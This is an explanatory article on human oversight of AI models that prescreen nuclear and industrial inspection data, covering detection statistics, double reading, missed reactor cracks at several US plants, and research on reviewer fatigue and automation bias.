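# Human Oversight of AI That Screens Safety-Critical Inspection Data

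## What is AI triage of inspection data, and what does an unflagged result mean?

AI triage of inspection data is the use of a trained model to sort the recordings from an inspection so that people can concentrate on the small part most likely to show a defect. Inspectors use ultrasound, for example, to check the head of a nuclear reactor, which is the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Between 60 and 80 metal tubes pass through the head so that operators can control the nuclear reaction. Heat and pressure can crack the metal around the openings for these tubes, which engineers call penetrations. According to *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), an EPRI Journal article from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an electricity industry research body, the ultrasonic data from one head are equivalent to four miles, and an analyst goes through them one click at a time. The signals that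 deserve a closer look may fill a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million.

### Why operators want triage

An analyst needs about 90 minutes to read the data from a single penetration, according to EPRI Journal, which cites the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. A whole head therefore takes 90 to 120 hours, and the work has to fit into an outage, when the reactor is off line for maintenance. Several qualified inspectors, from both the inspection company and the plant's owner, must be on hand for days, according to EPRI's *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022). In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, PNNL warns of a potential shortage of certified analysts.

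Fatigue is the other worry. Analysts work in shifts around the clock, and without triage they have to spread their attention evenly over all the data, although only a small fraction needs careful thought. This may cause them to miss flaws, but the argument relies on evidence from other jobs. Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, found no research on how people read recorded ultrasonic data, so they turned to studies of radiologists.

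Other industries face similar pressures. *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, 2023) notes that engineers have traditionally evaluated ultrasonic scans of aircraft structures by hand. For ships and offshore structures, Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* cites consistency and scalability as reasons to adopt AI.

These reasons do not all support the same arrangement. An operator who worries mainly about tired readers could have a model check the data and still have people read everything. Only prescreening saves reading time, because people review the records that the AI flags and leave the rest unread. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from those unread records.

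### How an inspection becomes a set of records

These inspections are nondestructive, meaning they examine a part "without doing harm" (Lozev, *NDE Overview*). Ultrasonic, eddy current and visual inspection are the most relevant here.

In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and detects the sound that returns. Undamaged metal produces a steady pattern. A crack scatters sound from its tips, and this scattered sound appears as a small arc in reactor head data. A crack on the inner surface can also interrupt the wave that travels along that surface from transmitter to receiver. EPRI trained its reactor head model to detect both signs.

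In eddy current inspection, a coil carrying alternating current induces circulating currents in nearby metal. A crack or corrosion changes their flow, and the probe detects the change. Evident's *Introduction to Eddy Current Testing*, a tutorial from an equipment maker, notes that the method works only on materials that conduct electricity. It inspects surfaces quickly but does not reach as deep as ultrasound. Inspectors use it on the thin tubes of steam generators, where a reactor's heat turns water into steam.

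Visual inspection means looking at an object, in person or by camera. *Intro to NDT* (2017), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of cameras on long jointed arms that inspect underground storage tanks.

AI triage needs stored data. In manual ultrasonic testing, the examiner moves the probe by hand and interprets the signal on the spot, so a model has no complete recording to sort afterwards. In an encoded examination, a motorised mechanism moves the probe and an encoder stores its position along with the signal. Analysts read the result later in several linked views. The stored data can also be divided into records, which are units that can each be flagged or not, such as an image, a segment of a scan or a length of tube.

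### From a score to a flag

Developers usually train a triage model on labelled examples, which are stretches of data where they already know whether a flaw is present. During training, the software compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The trained model then gives each new record a score, with higher scores for records that more closely resemble the flawed examples. A score of 0.4 means a 40% chance of a defect only if someone has checked that the scores match actual defect rates.

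The model flags every record that scores at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a record at 0.39 goes unflagged, and so does a record at 0.01. A flag may cover a small region of the data or be a box around a single suspicious signal. In the scheme that EPRI describes, a qualified inspector still decides what each flagged signal is. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), from ENIQ, the European network for the qualification of nuclear inspections, divides data analysis into detecting, characterising and sizing a flaw. A triage model only has to make a first pass at detection, but nobody will characterise or size a flaw that it doesn't flag.

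Moving the threshold trades false calls (flags or reports where there is no defect) against misses (real defects that go unreported). Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), saw this in older, rule-based software when they ran a widely used commercial program on eddy current data from a mock-up steam generator. The NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* shows a false call caused by a low voltage threshold and missed flaws caused by raising the detection threshold.

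Opinions differ on how much false calls matter. In its guide to software-assisted defect recognition, the standards body ASTM (2021) treats them as less critical than misses, which let a faulty part into service. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) warns in *PFI/PFP* that false indications can cause as many problems as missing a defect. Both positions make sense because the harm depends on what the false call leads to. Sending a crew to repair sound metal is expensive and may do damage. A false flag in triage needs only a short look from a trained person, at least while flags stay few enough for each to get one, which is a reason to set triage thresholds low.

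### An example inspection

Suppose an inspection produces 100,000 records, and 20 of them contain one defect each. The AI flags 3% of the records, which is the average for the reactor head field trials according to EPRI Journal. The flagged records include 19 of the 20 with defects. All the numbers except the 3% are invented.

| | Defect present | No defect | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 19 | 2,981 | 3,000 |
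| Unflagged | 1 | 96,999 | 97,000 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The standard measures all come from this table:

- Prevalence is the share of records that contain a real defect: 20 of 100,000, or 0.02%.
- The flag rate is the share of all records that the AI flags: 3,000 of 100,000, or 3%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real defects that the AI detects: 19 of 20, or 95%.
- The false call rate is the share of defect-free records that the AI flags: 2,981 of 99,980, also about 3%.
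- The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged records that are in fact free of defects: 96,999 of 97,000, or about 99.999%.

Fewer than 1 in 150 flags turns out to be a defect, which is normal for triage. EPRI expects most flags in reactor head inspections to mark harmless conditions, such as interference from a weld, that a person has to recognise as harmless.

Sensitivity counts all defects equally, but a deep crack is usually both more dangerous and easier to detect than a shallow one. Inspectors therefore prefer to state the probability of detection (POD), the chance of detecting a defect, as a function of the defect's size or another property. Kupperman, Bakhtiari and colleagues, for instance, had eleven teams analyse data from a mock-up steam generator to estimate POD by flaw size or severity. Suppose a model has a POD of 50% for cracks one millimetre deep and 99% for cracks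 five millimetres deep. It will find about 10 of the 20 defects if they are all shallow, and probably all 20 if they are deep, so the same model's sensitivity will be about twice as high in the second case. A POD curve avoids this problem, although the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) cautions that realistic curves are hard to produce by practical trials.

A second curve, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, shows the effect of the threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false call rate at every possible threshold. ENIQ recommends it for data in which defects are rare. Sensitivity is calculated only from records with defects, and the false call rate only from records without them, so a high proportion of sound records does not by itself improve the curve.

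### Why a negative predictive value of 99.999% means so little

The negative predictive value has no such protection. It also seems to be the figure the operator needs, the probability that an unflagged record is sound, so a value of 99.999% sounds conclusive.

Flagging 3,000 records at random, instead of using the model, would catch an average of 0.6 of the 20 defects and leave 19.4 among the 97,000 unflagged records. The negative predictive value would still be 99.98%. The worst possible model, which would flag 3,000 sound records and miss all 20 defects, would reach 99.979%, about two hundredths of a percentage point below a perfect model.

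The algebra shows where the high figure comes from. Write *p* for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the flag rate. The chance that an unflagged record contains a defect is

*p* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*).

With the example's numbers this is 0.0002 × 0.05 / 0.97, or about 1 in 97,000. The model contributes the fraction (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*), which is about 0.05, so an unflagged record is roughly twenty times less likely to contain a defect than a record picked at random. That is a real improvement over the lottery, which flags at random and so has *s* equal to *f* and a fraction of 1. But the chance of a defect is low mostly because *p* was already only 0.0002 before the model screened anything.

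The assumed prevalence can also be wrong. RBN Energy's *Tube Cracking Complicates Plans to Restart Palisades Nuclear Plant* reports, citing an NRC document, that inspectors found indications of cracking in 1,163 of more than 16,000 steam generator tubes (about 7%) at the Michigan plant, which "far exceeded estimates" based on the plant's history. If 7% of the records in the example contained defects, and the model kept its sensitivity and false call rate, it would leave 350 defects unflagged instead of 1. The negative predictive value would fall only to 99.6%. An operator should therefore ask how many defects remain among the unflagged records and how large they are likely to be.

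The rarity of defects also makes overall accuracy misleading. The example's model is wrong about 2,982 records, which makes it 97% accurate, but calling every record sound without the model would be 99.98% accurate. Sanquist and Harrison describe a similar effect in radiology, where early studies found that experienced readers missed 30% of the chest images that showed disease and misread 2% of the normal ones. Because most images are normal, the overall error rate was only 3.5 to 4%.

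### "Not flagged", "nothing found" and "no defect"

People who discuss triage easily slide between three statements about a record, and they need different evidence.

An unflagged result means that the record's score fell below the threshold, and a person may never have looked at the record. In ASTM's terminology for nondestructive testing, an examiner interprets an indication as false, nonrelevant or relevant, and relevant indications are then accepted or rejected. Under prescreening, an unflagged record never goes through this process, so nobody has judged it harmless.

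"Reviewed and nothing found" means that a person examined the data. This is stronger evidence than an unflagged result because a trained reader can notice things the model never learned, but the reader can still miss a flaw. At the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in North Carolina, analysts missed a 0.26-inch indication during a 2012 inspection, and a review of the ultrasonic data revealed it in May 2013. Sanquist and Harrison cite fatigue and poor working conditions as likely contributors. The NRC says in a report on human factors that, over the past two decades, inspectors have missed flaws in reactor components that the equipment and procedures in use could have detected.

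Neither a low score nor a careful reading can establish that the metal has no defect, because a flaw may lie outside the scanned volume or return a signal too weak to stand out. An operator can still clear a record, which means accepting it as free of relevant defects and taking no further action. Clearing is a decision that somebody has to justify. If a plant's software automatically closes every unflagged record, the plant has made that decision for 97,000 records based on a threshold.

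The table above also shows how many unflagged records are defective, which no operator would know. Someone who reads only the flagged records can fill in the top row, assuming that the readers recognise every defect they see, and knows that 97,000 records remain. If 10 of those were defective instead of 1, the model's sensitivity would be 66% instead of 95%, but the flagged records would look exactly the same.

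## What part can the AI play, and who then answers for the unflagged data?

A model can check people's work after they finish, alert them while they read the data, choose which data they read, or replace them. ENIQ sets out these four uses in its recommended practice on machine learning. They differ most in what happens to a defect that the model doesn't flag.

| Use | What the person sees | What an AI miss leads to | Who is responsible for unflagged areas |
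|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | All the data, without the AI's results | The person's own reading can still find the defect | The person |
| Alerts during full reading | All the data, with the AI's marks | The person can still find it, but may look less carefully where there is no mark | The person |
| Prescreening | Only the areas the AI flags | Nobody looks, and the defect stays in service | The model |
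| Autonomous analysis | Nothing, or only the final result | Nobody looks, and nobody checks the flags either | The model |

ENIQ states the responsibility outright only for alerts and prescreening. The other two entries follow from who does the reading.

ENIQ calls the independent check the most conservative approach. An AI miss usually does no harm there because a person has already read all the data. But the check is partly meant to expose false calls, so a person who found a real crack might withdraw the finding if the model doesn't flag it. ENIQ rejects the argument that a model in this role needs no qualification, because people who know the model's results may change their own. It concludes that all four uses need qualification.

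Under prescreening, reviewers can hardly answer for records they were not shown, so ENIQ assigns responsibility for unflagged areas to the model. ENIQ also classifies a model that processes the data before anyone reads them as prescreening. Such a model could weaken a flaw's signal even if people then looked at every record.

### The arithmetic of prescreening

Prescreening reports a defect only if two things happen in series: the AI flags it and a person recognises it. The sensitivity of the whole process is therefore

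*s*(AI) × *s*(human, given a flag).

In the example inspection, the AI flags 19 of the 20 defects, or 95%. If reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged defects, the process detects 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all defects, or about 17 of 20. The AI misses one defect and the reviewers miss about two, so most of the missed defects in this example are in records that a person looked at.

Whether 0.855 is good depends on what share of the defects people would find by reading all 100,000 records. If they would find 80%, prescreening finds more. If they would find 90%, prescreening finds fewer, and reviewers would have to recognise about 95% of the flagged defects to match full reading. If they would find more than 95%, even perfect reviewers couldn't match full reading, because the AI flags only 95% of the defects.

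If a person would judge each record the same way with or without a flag, prescreening could only reduce detection, because it removes records from review. Any gain in detection has to come from people recognising defects among 3,000 records that they would have overlooked among 100,000. I think this is the central empirical claim behind prescreening as a safety measure, and an operator has to measure whether it holds.

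### Two full readings

Double reading works differently. Two readers go through all the data, and a defect counts as found if either of them reports it, so it escapes only if both miss it. The combined sensitivity is

1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂).

With an AI at 0.95 and a person at 0.90, this gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995.

The multiplication assumes that the misses are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a defect the AI missed than any other defect. In practice, readers tend to struggle with the same faint or unusual signals. If the person misses half of what the AI misses, the combined detection rate falls to 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Out of 1,000 defects, both then miss 25 instead of 5, although the AI still finds 950 on its own and the person still finds 900.

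Correlated misses have the opposite effect on prescreening. The person misses 100 of the 1,000 defects, but the AI didn't flag 25 of those, which leaves 75 misses among the 950 it flagged. Prescreening therefore finds 875 defects, compared with 855 if the misses were independent. This is one reason to measure human sensitivity directly on flagged defects instead of using a figure from full readings.

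The formula for double reading also leaves out the step where someone decides who is right when the readers disagree. With 3,000 AI flags, there will be many disagreements. In the independent case, both readers find 855 of the 1,000 defects and only one of them finds another 140. If the person settling disagreements upholds nine in ten of those 140, the process reports 981 defects instead of 995.

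### Primary, secondary and resolution analysis

Steam generator inspection has used this kind of double reading for decades. A primary and a secondary analyst each review the eddy current data, and a resolution analyst settles the differences between their reports. The NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* describes an exercise on a mock-up steam generator in which all eleven teams had these three roles, to match field practice.

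Software can replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both. Zetec (2016), which sells such software, cites a 2015 EPRI survey in which more than 95% of plants used automated analysis for the secondary reading. Framatome, another vendor, offers its system for paired or single-pass analysis and advertises that it typically needs a crew one third the size of that for manual analysis.

The Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas used software to prescreen data for the primary analysis. According to the NRC's *Comanche Peak Steam Electric Station* (2003), a special inspection report, the program listed every signal that met its rules, and an analyst then went through the list. A secondary analyst read all the data, so a crack that the program missed could still be found. Two resolution analysts, one from each team, had to agree before a reported sign of degradation could be dropped.

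### What happened at Comanche Peak

Operators shut down Unit 1 on 28 September 2002 because a steam generator tube was leaking. The crack was about 0.9 inches long and, over most of that length, went about 90% of the way through the tube wall, according to the NRC's *Failure to Detect Freespan Cracks in PWR Steam Generator Tubes* (2003). The 2001 inspection data already contained a clearly detectable signal at the same place, but neither the primary nor the secondary analysis had reported it.

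Both had applied the same rule. The plant's guidelines required analysts to report a signal if its phase angle, which they also use to estimate depth, fell within a certain range. A ding, a small deformation of the tube wall, had shifted the crack's signal outside that range. The guidelines set a wider range for places with a ding, but the probe had wobbled as it passed through the bend in the tube, and the wobble hid the ding.

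The program could only follow the rule, but the secondary analyst had some discretion. The NRC inspectors thought an experienced analyst should have realised that so much wobble could hide a ding. The analyst appeared to them to have applied the rule literally. The plant had the data read twice, but the second reading added nothing to the first for this crack.

The plant then widened the range, inspected the tubes again, and found about 20 such cracks. According to the NRC, both analyses had detected 5 of them, only one analysis had detected another 7, and neither had detected the other 8. The plant found those 8 only because it was examining the same stretches of tube with a more detailed probe for other reasons. One of them was 1.6 inches long and measured 64% of the way through the tube wall. The plant had to plug any tube with a flaw deeper than 40%.

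These numbers are weaker evidence of correlated misses than they look. The two analyses made 17 detections between them. If their misses had been independent, both would still have missed six or seven of the 20 cracks, which is not many fewer than the eight they did miss. Both analyses were poor at finding cracks with weak signals, and the program ignored anything below 0.2 volts. However, eight is an undercount. Retrained analysts read all the data a third time and found cracks in six more tubes, and the original analyses had reported signals in only two of those. The leaking tube is better evidence of correlated misses, because the NRC traced both misses there to one cause.

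The resolution step also failed. In one of the six tubes, both original analyses had reported the signal, but the resolution analysts compared it with data from 1999 and judged that it hadn't changed enough to matter. The crack turned out to be more than 2.5 inches long. In another tube, a resolution analyst overruled a correct call from the primary analysis. The NRC inspectors also found that the analyst preparing the primary report had "inexplicably" deleted a signal that the program had reported. A more detailed second look doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In the mock-up exercise, data from a more detailed probe sometimes led analysts to dismiss real flaws in dented areas.

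The NRC recommends comparing what the two teams report. If one team misses a large fraction of what the other finds, the plant should ask why. This check takes little extra work because it uses data the plant already has. Agreement between the teams offers little reassurance, though, since the two analyses agreed about the leaking tube in 2001.

In *EA-04-009* (2004), the enforcement letter that closed the case, the NRC cited the plant's operator, TXU Energy, for failing to identify the flaw and take the tube out of service. The screening program had passed the same qualification as the human analysts, but the notice does not distinguish between the program's miss and the analyst's. The company that relies on the model still answers to the regulator, so ENIQ's statement that the model takes over responsibility is best understood as identifying the part of the process that has to detect the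 flaws, and therefore what the qualification has to prove.

### What makes two readings independent

When software replaces both analysts, EPRI's guidelines, as the NRC describes them, require independent systems and define independence by the type of algorithm. Two products that detect signals in a similar way may not qualify, even if they come from different vendors. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the software has characterised the signals. If that team sees only the signals that the software reported, it can't find a crack that both programs missed.

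Settings matter as much as algorithms. Two different programs with the same voltage threshold will both miss a crack whose signal falls below it, and at Comanche Peak even a person and a program failed together because they shared a reporting rule. Quality Magazine's *Advancing NDT Analysis* describes two ways to separate a pair of automated analyses. They can be configured to process the data differently, or the probe can carry two different test coils, which amounts to two tests in a single pass. The second goes further because the readings no longer depend on the same signal, although a wobbling probe could still disturb both coils.

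For trained models, the training data are another common cause. Two models trained on the same examples are likely to have the same gaps. If a model is trained on analysts' past reports, its training labels mark the metal as sound wherever the analysts overlooked a flaw. Pairing that model with those analysts would give much less protection than the multiplication implies.

*Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by combining three models that work in different ways. One looks for known kinds of defect in a top-down image of the part, another looks for anomalies in cross-sections, and the third processes the full volume of data. On two carbon fibre components with 36 manufactured defects, the combination improved the F1 score, a measure that penalises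 both misses and false calls, by up to 17.2% over single models. This is encouraging, but the defects were artificial, and all three models used the same scans, so they would all have missed a defect that returned no usable signal.

Finally, the person and the AI must read the data without seeing each other's results. A person who sees the AI's marks before finishing their own report is giving a second opinion on the AI's reading, so the 0.995 figure no longer applies. The simplest safeguard is to have the person submit a report before the software shows its results. It may also help not to tell the resolution analyst which calls came from the software, in case they trust it too much or too little.

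### Combining prescreening with ordinary review

An operator without the resources for two full readings has intermediate options. People can review all the flags and some of the unflagged records, or two people can review each flag. The table compares these options for the example inspection. Its figures are based on three assumptions: a reviewer recognises 90% of flagged defects, a reviewer finds half of the defects in any unflagged records they read, and a second reviewer catches half of the flagged defects that the first one dismisses.

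| Arrangement | Records read, counting repeats | Expected defects found, of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prescreening alone | 3,000 | 17.1 |
| Plus a random tenth of the unflagged records | 12,700 | 17.15 |
| Plus a tenth chosen well enough to contain half of the AI's misses | 12,700 | 17.35 |
| Plus all the unflagged records | 100,000 | 17.6 |
| Plus a second reviewer for every flag, but no unflagged records | 6,000 | 18.05 |

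With an AI this sensitive, the second reviewer is the best use of extra time. Reading a random tenth of the unflagged records more than quadruples the work and finds almost nothing, because those records contain only one defect.

The ranking changes if the AI is worse than the operator believes. Suppose it flags only 10 of the 20 defects. Prescreening alone then finds 9. Adding a second reviewer for every flag raises this to 9.5, while reading all the unflagged records instead raises it to 14. Ordinary review of unflagged records finds few extra defects for the effort when the model works well, but it becomes the main protection when the model doesn't.

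A simulation of US food assistance payments shows the same pattern. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) varied which payment errors an AI could detect. Across these variations, 14 to 27 of 27 jurisdictions met the target when people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged, and 25 to 27 met it when ordinary review of unflagged cases followed. The protection depends on how many unflagged records people read. In the example with the weaker AI, reading a random tenth of them would add, on average, only half a defect to the 9 that prescreening finds.

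## How reliable are human reviewers, with and without AI flags?

Operators compare prescreening with having people read all the data, so they need to know how often those people miss flaws. In two reactor head inspections, analysts at Shearon Harris apparently overlooked a signal, while analysts at Palisades saw one but decided it wasn't a flaw.

### Two cracks in recorded data

In spring 2012, analysts found cracks in four of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the reactor head, at Shearon Harris, and the plant repaired them. The analysts missed a crack in a fifth nozzle, number 49. According to the NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), a special inspection report, the miss was discovered because the plant had asked EPRI to review the old data before the next outage. The reactor was at 98% power, and the operator had to shut it down. New scans showed that the crack was 0.314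 inches long and went about a quarter of the way through the nozzle wall, with no leak.

The crack was new in 2012, since the NRC's *Harris Special Inspection* (2013) mentions no evidence of it in earlier examinations. The analysts knew what such cracks looked like because they had just found four. Duke Energy's *Licensee Event Report 2013-001-00* (2013) attributes the miss to a lack of rules on independent analysis, fatigue and distraction, and mentions a noisy, active work area. A check of all the 2012 data found no other missed cracks, so the original analysts had reported four of the five now known.

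After this miss, Framatome, the contractor that inspected the Palisades reactor head in Michigan, focused its analysts' refresher training entirely on cracks that start on the outside of the tube, as the one in nozzle 49 had. That training contributed to the next miss. On 10 November 2018, a visual inspection found dried boric acid, a residue of leaking coolant, beside nozzle 25. Framatome had recently finished its ultrasonic examination without reporting a flaw there. According to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant, Unit 1* (2019), the agency's inspectors asked about the ultrasonic data, and Framatome reviewed it again. This time it found a crack 1.4 inches long that had started on the inside of the tube and gone all the way through. Further checks found cracks in two more nozzles.

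The signals had been detectable since 2007, but Framatome's analysts misread them in all seven of their examinations of the nozzles between 2007 and 2018. All of them had passed a test that included inside cracks, but the contractor's staff had not seen a real one since about 2002.

*Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Inc., No. 99901300/2019-201* (2019) explains why the error lasted so long. The tubes at Palisades are thin and had shrunk near the welds, so the analysts mistook the crack's signal for shrinkage. They compared each scan only with the one from the previous outage, about 18 months earlier, and the signal hardly changed in that time. A comparison with data from three outages back would have made the growth obvious. The examination also used six pairs of transducers instead of the usual two and needed many repeat scans, so the analysts had a lot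 of complicated data to review. Sanquist and Harrison say the crack grew over 12 years.

In both cases the flaw was visible in the recorded data, the procedure was qualified to find it, and nobody had reviewed the data independently. The evidence that a second reader would have caught the crack is stronger for Shearon Harris, where EPRI's reviewers found it without a leak to guide them. At Palisades, the people who looked again already knew about the boric acid. Framatome then picked four other nozzles for EPRI to review, and two of them needed an eddy current test because the ultrasonic data was inconclusive.

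Examiners at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, like those at Palisades, explained signals away. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Inspections*, recounts a talk by Stephen Cumblidge of the NRC about two cracks, each about six inches long, that workers found in welds there in 2007. Data from 1999 and 2005 had already contained signs of both, but examiners had taken them for noise or similar effects. Cases like these become known only when someone finds the flaw later, so they show how people miss flaws but not how often.

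### What the PNNL researchers found

Sanquist and Harrison investigated the human factors behind the two reactor head misses. They broke an encoded examination down into its tasks, interviewed seven ultrasonic examiners with 10 to 38 years of experience, and reviewed research on how radiologists read images. The examiners came from three of the four main companies that do this work in US plants.

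The interviewees talked most about knowledge and experience, how they work through the data, and the complexity of the task. Several described pressure to finish, and one recalled plant managers outside the door asking every five minutes whether he was done. Only one comment in the seven interviews was about cognitive factors, although the researchers think biased judgement was central at Palisades. They suggest that people are generally unaware of their own biases, so someone else has to check the work.

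Kim and Mansfield (2014) classified errors in radiology, and Sanquist and Harrison reproduce their classification. In 42% of the errors, the reader didn't see the finding. In another 22%, the reader stopped searching after finding something else. Faulty reasoning accounted for 9%, and relying too heavily on an earlier report for 6%.

An AI flag should help most with the first two kinds, because it directs reviewers to a place they might otherwise pass over. It does less for a reviewer who has already seen the signal and has an innocent explanation for it. A flag on nozzle 49 might well have prevented the miss at Shearon Harris, but a flag on nozzle 25 at Palisades would have pointed analysts to a signal they had been calling shrinkage for years.

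The study proposes remedies including blind double reading, a quiet room for analysis, checklists, more practice on difficult data, better shift schedules, and finishing a set of data without interruption. The researchers did not test any of these on encoded ultrasonic data, so most of the support comes from medicine or from the interviews.

### Rare defects

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. They asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

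When targets are rare, people seem to give up searching sooner, because they usually find nothing, and to demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) proposed a less worrying explanation in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They argued that volunteers fall into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often notice the mistake at once, and misses fell sharply when volunteers could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. An undo button is cheap to add and worth having, but it won't prevent all of these misses.

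Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Some of that difference may come from people reading differently when they know they are taking part in a test.

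An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003), in *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, had 14 readers examine chest images at prevalences between 2% and 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. But they measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which does not change if readers only become more reluctant to report disease. Both results could be right, because readers may distinguish diseased from healthy images equally well at every prevalence but require stronger evidence to report disease when it is rare, and so miss a larger share of it.

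It can be reasonable for reviewers to require stronger evidence when cracks are rare. Suppose a signal is 200 times as likely to come from a crack as from harmless metal. If one record in two is cracked, the signal almost certainly means a crack. If one record in 5,000 is cracked, the chance is only about 4%. But a 4% chance of a crack in a reactor head still deserves a closer look, and a reviewer who asks "is this probably a crack?" will dismiss it. Reviewers need a different question, such as whether they can rule out a crack.

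### Long sessions

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, also tends to decline with time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and 28% in the last. Most of the decline had occurred by the second half hour, so a two-hour limit would have prevented very little of it.

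Real inspection work doesn't always follow this pattern. Sanquist and Harrison report that Drury and colleagues found no such decline in simulations of aircraft inspection. The largest test, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), comes from breast screening in England. It randomised whether two readers went through each batch in the same order or in opposite orders. If readers missed more cancers towards the end of a batch, opposite orders should have helped, because the two would no longer be tired at the same cases. Among more than a million women, the change made no significant difference to cancer detection. Each batch contained only a few dozen women, so the result is weak evidence about someone who reads ultrasonic data for ten hours.

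Radiologists become less accurate after a day of reading, and Sanquist and Harrison cite an experiment in which tired readers reported fewer true findings and fewer false ones. This resembles the way people require stronger evidence before reporting rare targets. Sanquist and Harrison also cite an analysis of industrial safety and efficiency data in which the risk was 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Inspections during an outage run around the clock, so night work probably deserves at least as much attention as the length of a single session.

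### Dismissing a true flag, trusting silence

Reviewers can trust AI output too little or too much. After hundreds of false flags, they may dismiss a true one. They may also take the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is there, which is a form of automation bias.

In *Clinically Missed Cancer*, Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) measured how often radiologists ignore correct flags. Eight radiologists read 300 mammograms, some with cancers that the original readers had missed. They could use marks from computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The radiologists ignored 71% of the marks that correctly pointed to a cancer. That figure is probably too high for ordinary work, because the study deliberately used cancers that had already been missed once. Even so, it shows that a correct flag does not guarantee that the reviewer will act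 on it. At Comanche Peak, too, an analyst deleted a correct signal from the program's list.

*Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provides evidence for the second mistake. In the study, 20 readers with the CAD output and 19 others without it examined 60 cases, half of them with cancer. The researchers deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. For cancers with no mark at all, readers with CAD made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. Some of the gap could reflect differences in skill between the two groups, but it is too large to dismiss easily.

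The harm from CAD varies with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues analysed the decisions of 50 readers on 180 cases. CAD slightly raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers on the easier cancers, by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the sensitivity of the six best readers on the difficult cancers by 14.5 points. An average across all readers and cases would hide this difference. The drop among the best readers matters for inspection because operators rely on their best analysts for difficult signals.

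Newer AI has not removed the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. The radiologists were choosing among rating categories, which is more open to suggestion than deciding whether an obvious crack is present.

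Training in AI may not protect people from wrong AI advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave written cases to 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85%, and those who received some wrong advice scored about 73%. Diagnosing from written cases is less similar to reading scans than the tasks in the mammography experiments are.

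In *A human factors perspective on the use of automated aids in the evaluation of NDT data* (2016), Bertovic describes the same two mistakes in industrial work, where people accepted some of an automated aid's wrong results and rejected some of its correct ones. Simply telling people to trust the software less, or more, would reduce one mistake and encourage the other.

Relying on AI could also make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. An operator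 that expects analysts to take over when the AI fails should still test whether they can do the work without it.

When AI prescreens the data, reviewers see only the flagged records, so dismissing one of the few true flags becomes the more important mistake for them to avoid. The operator has already decided to trust the AI on the unflagged records. Reviewers can still trust the absence of a flag within a flagged record, for instance by checking the marked signal and ignoring a crack beside it.

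### One defect in 158 flags

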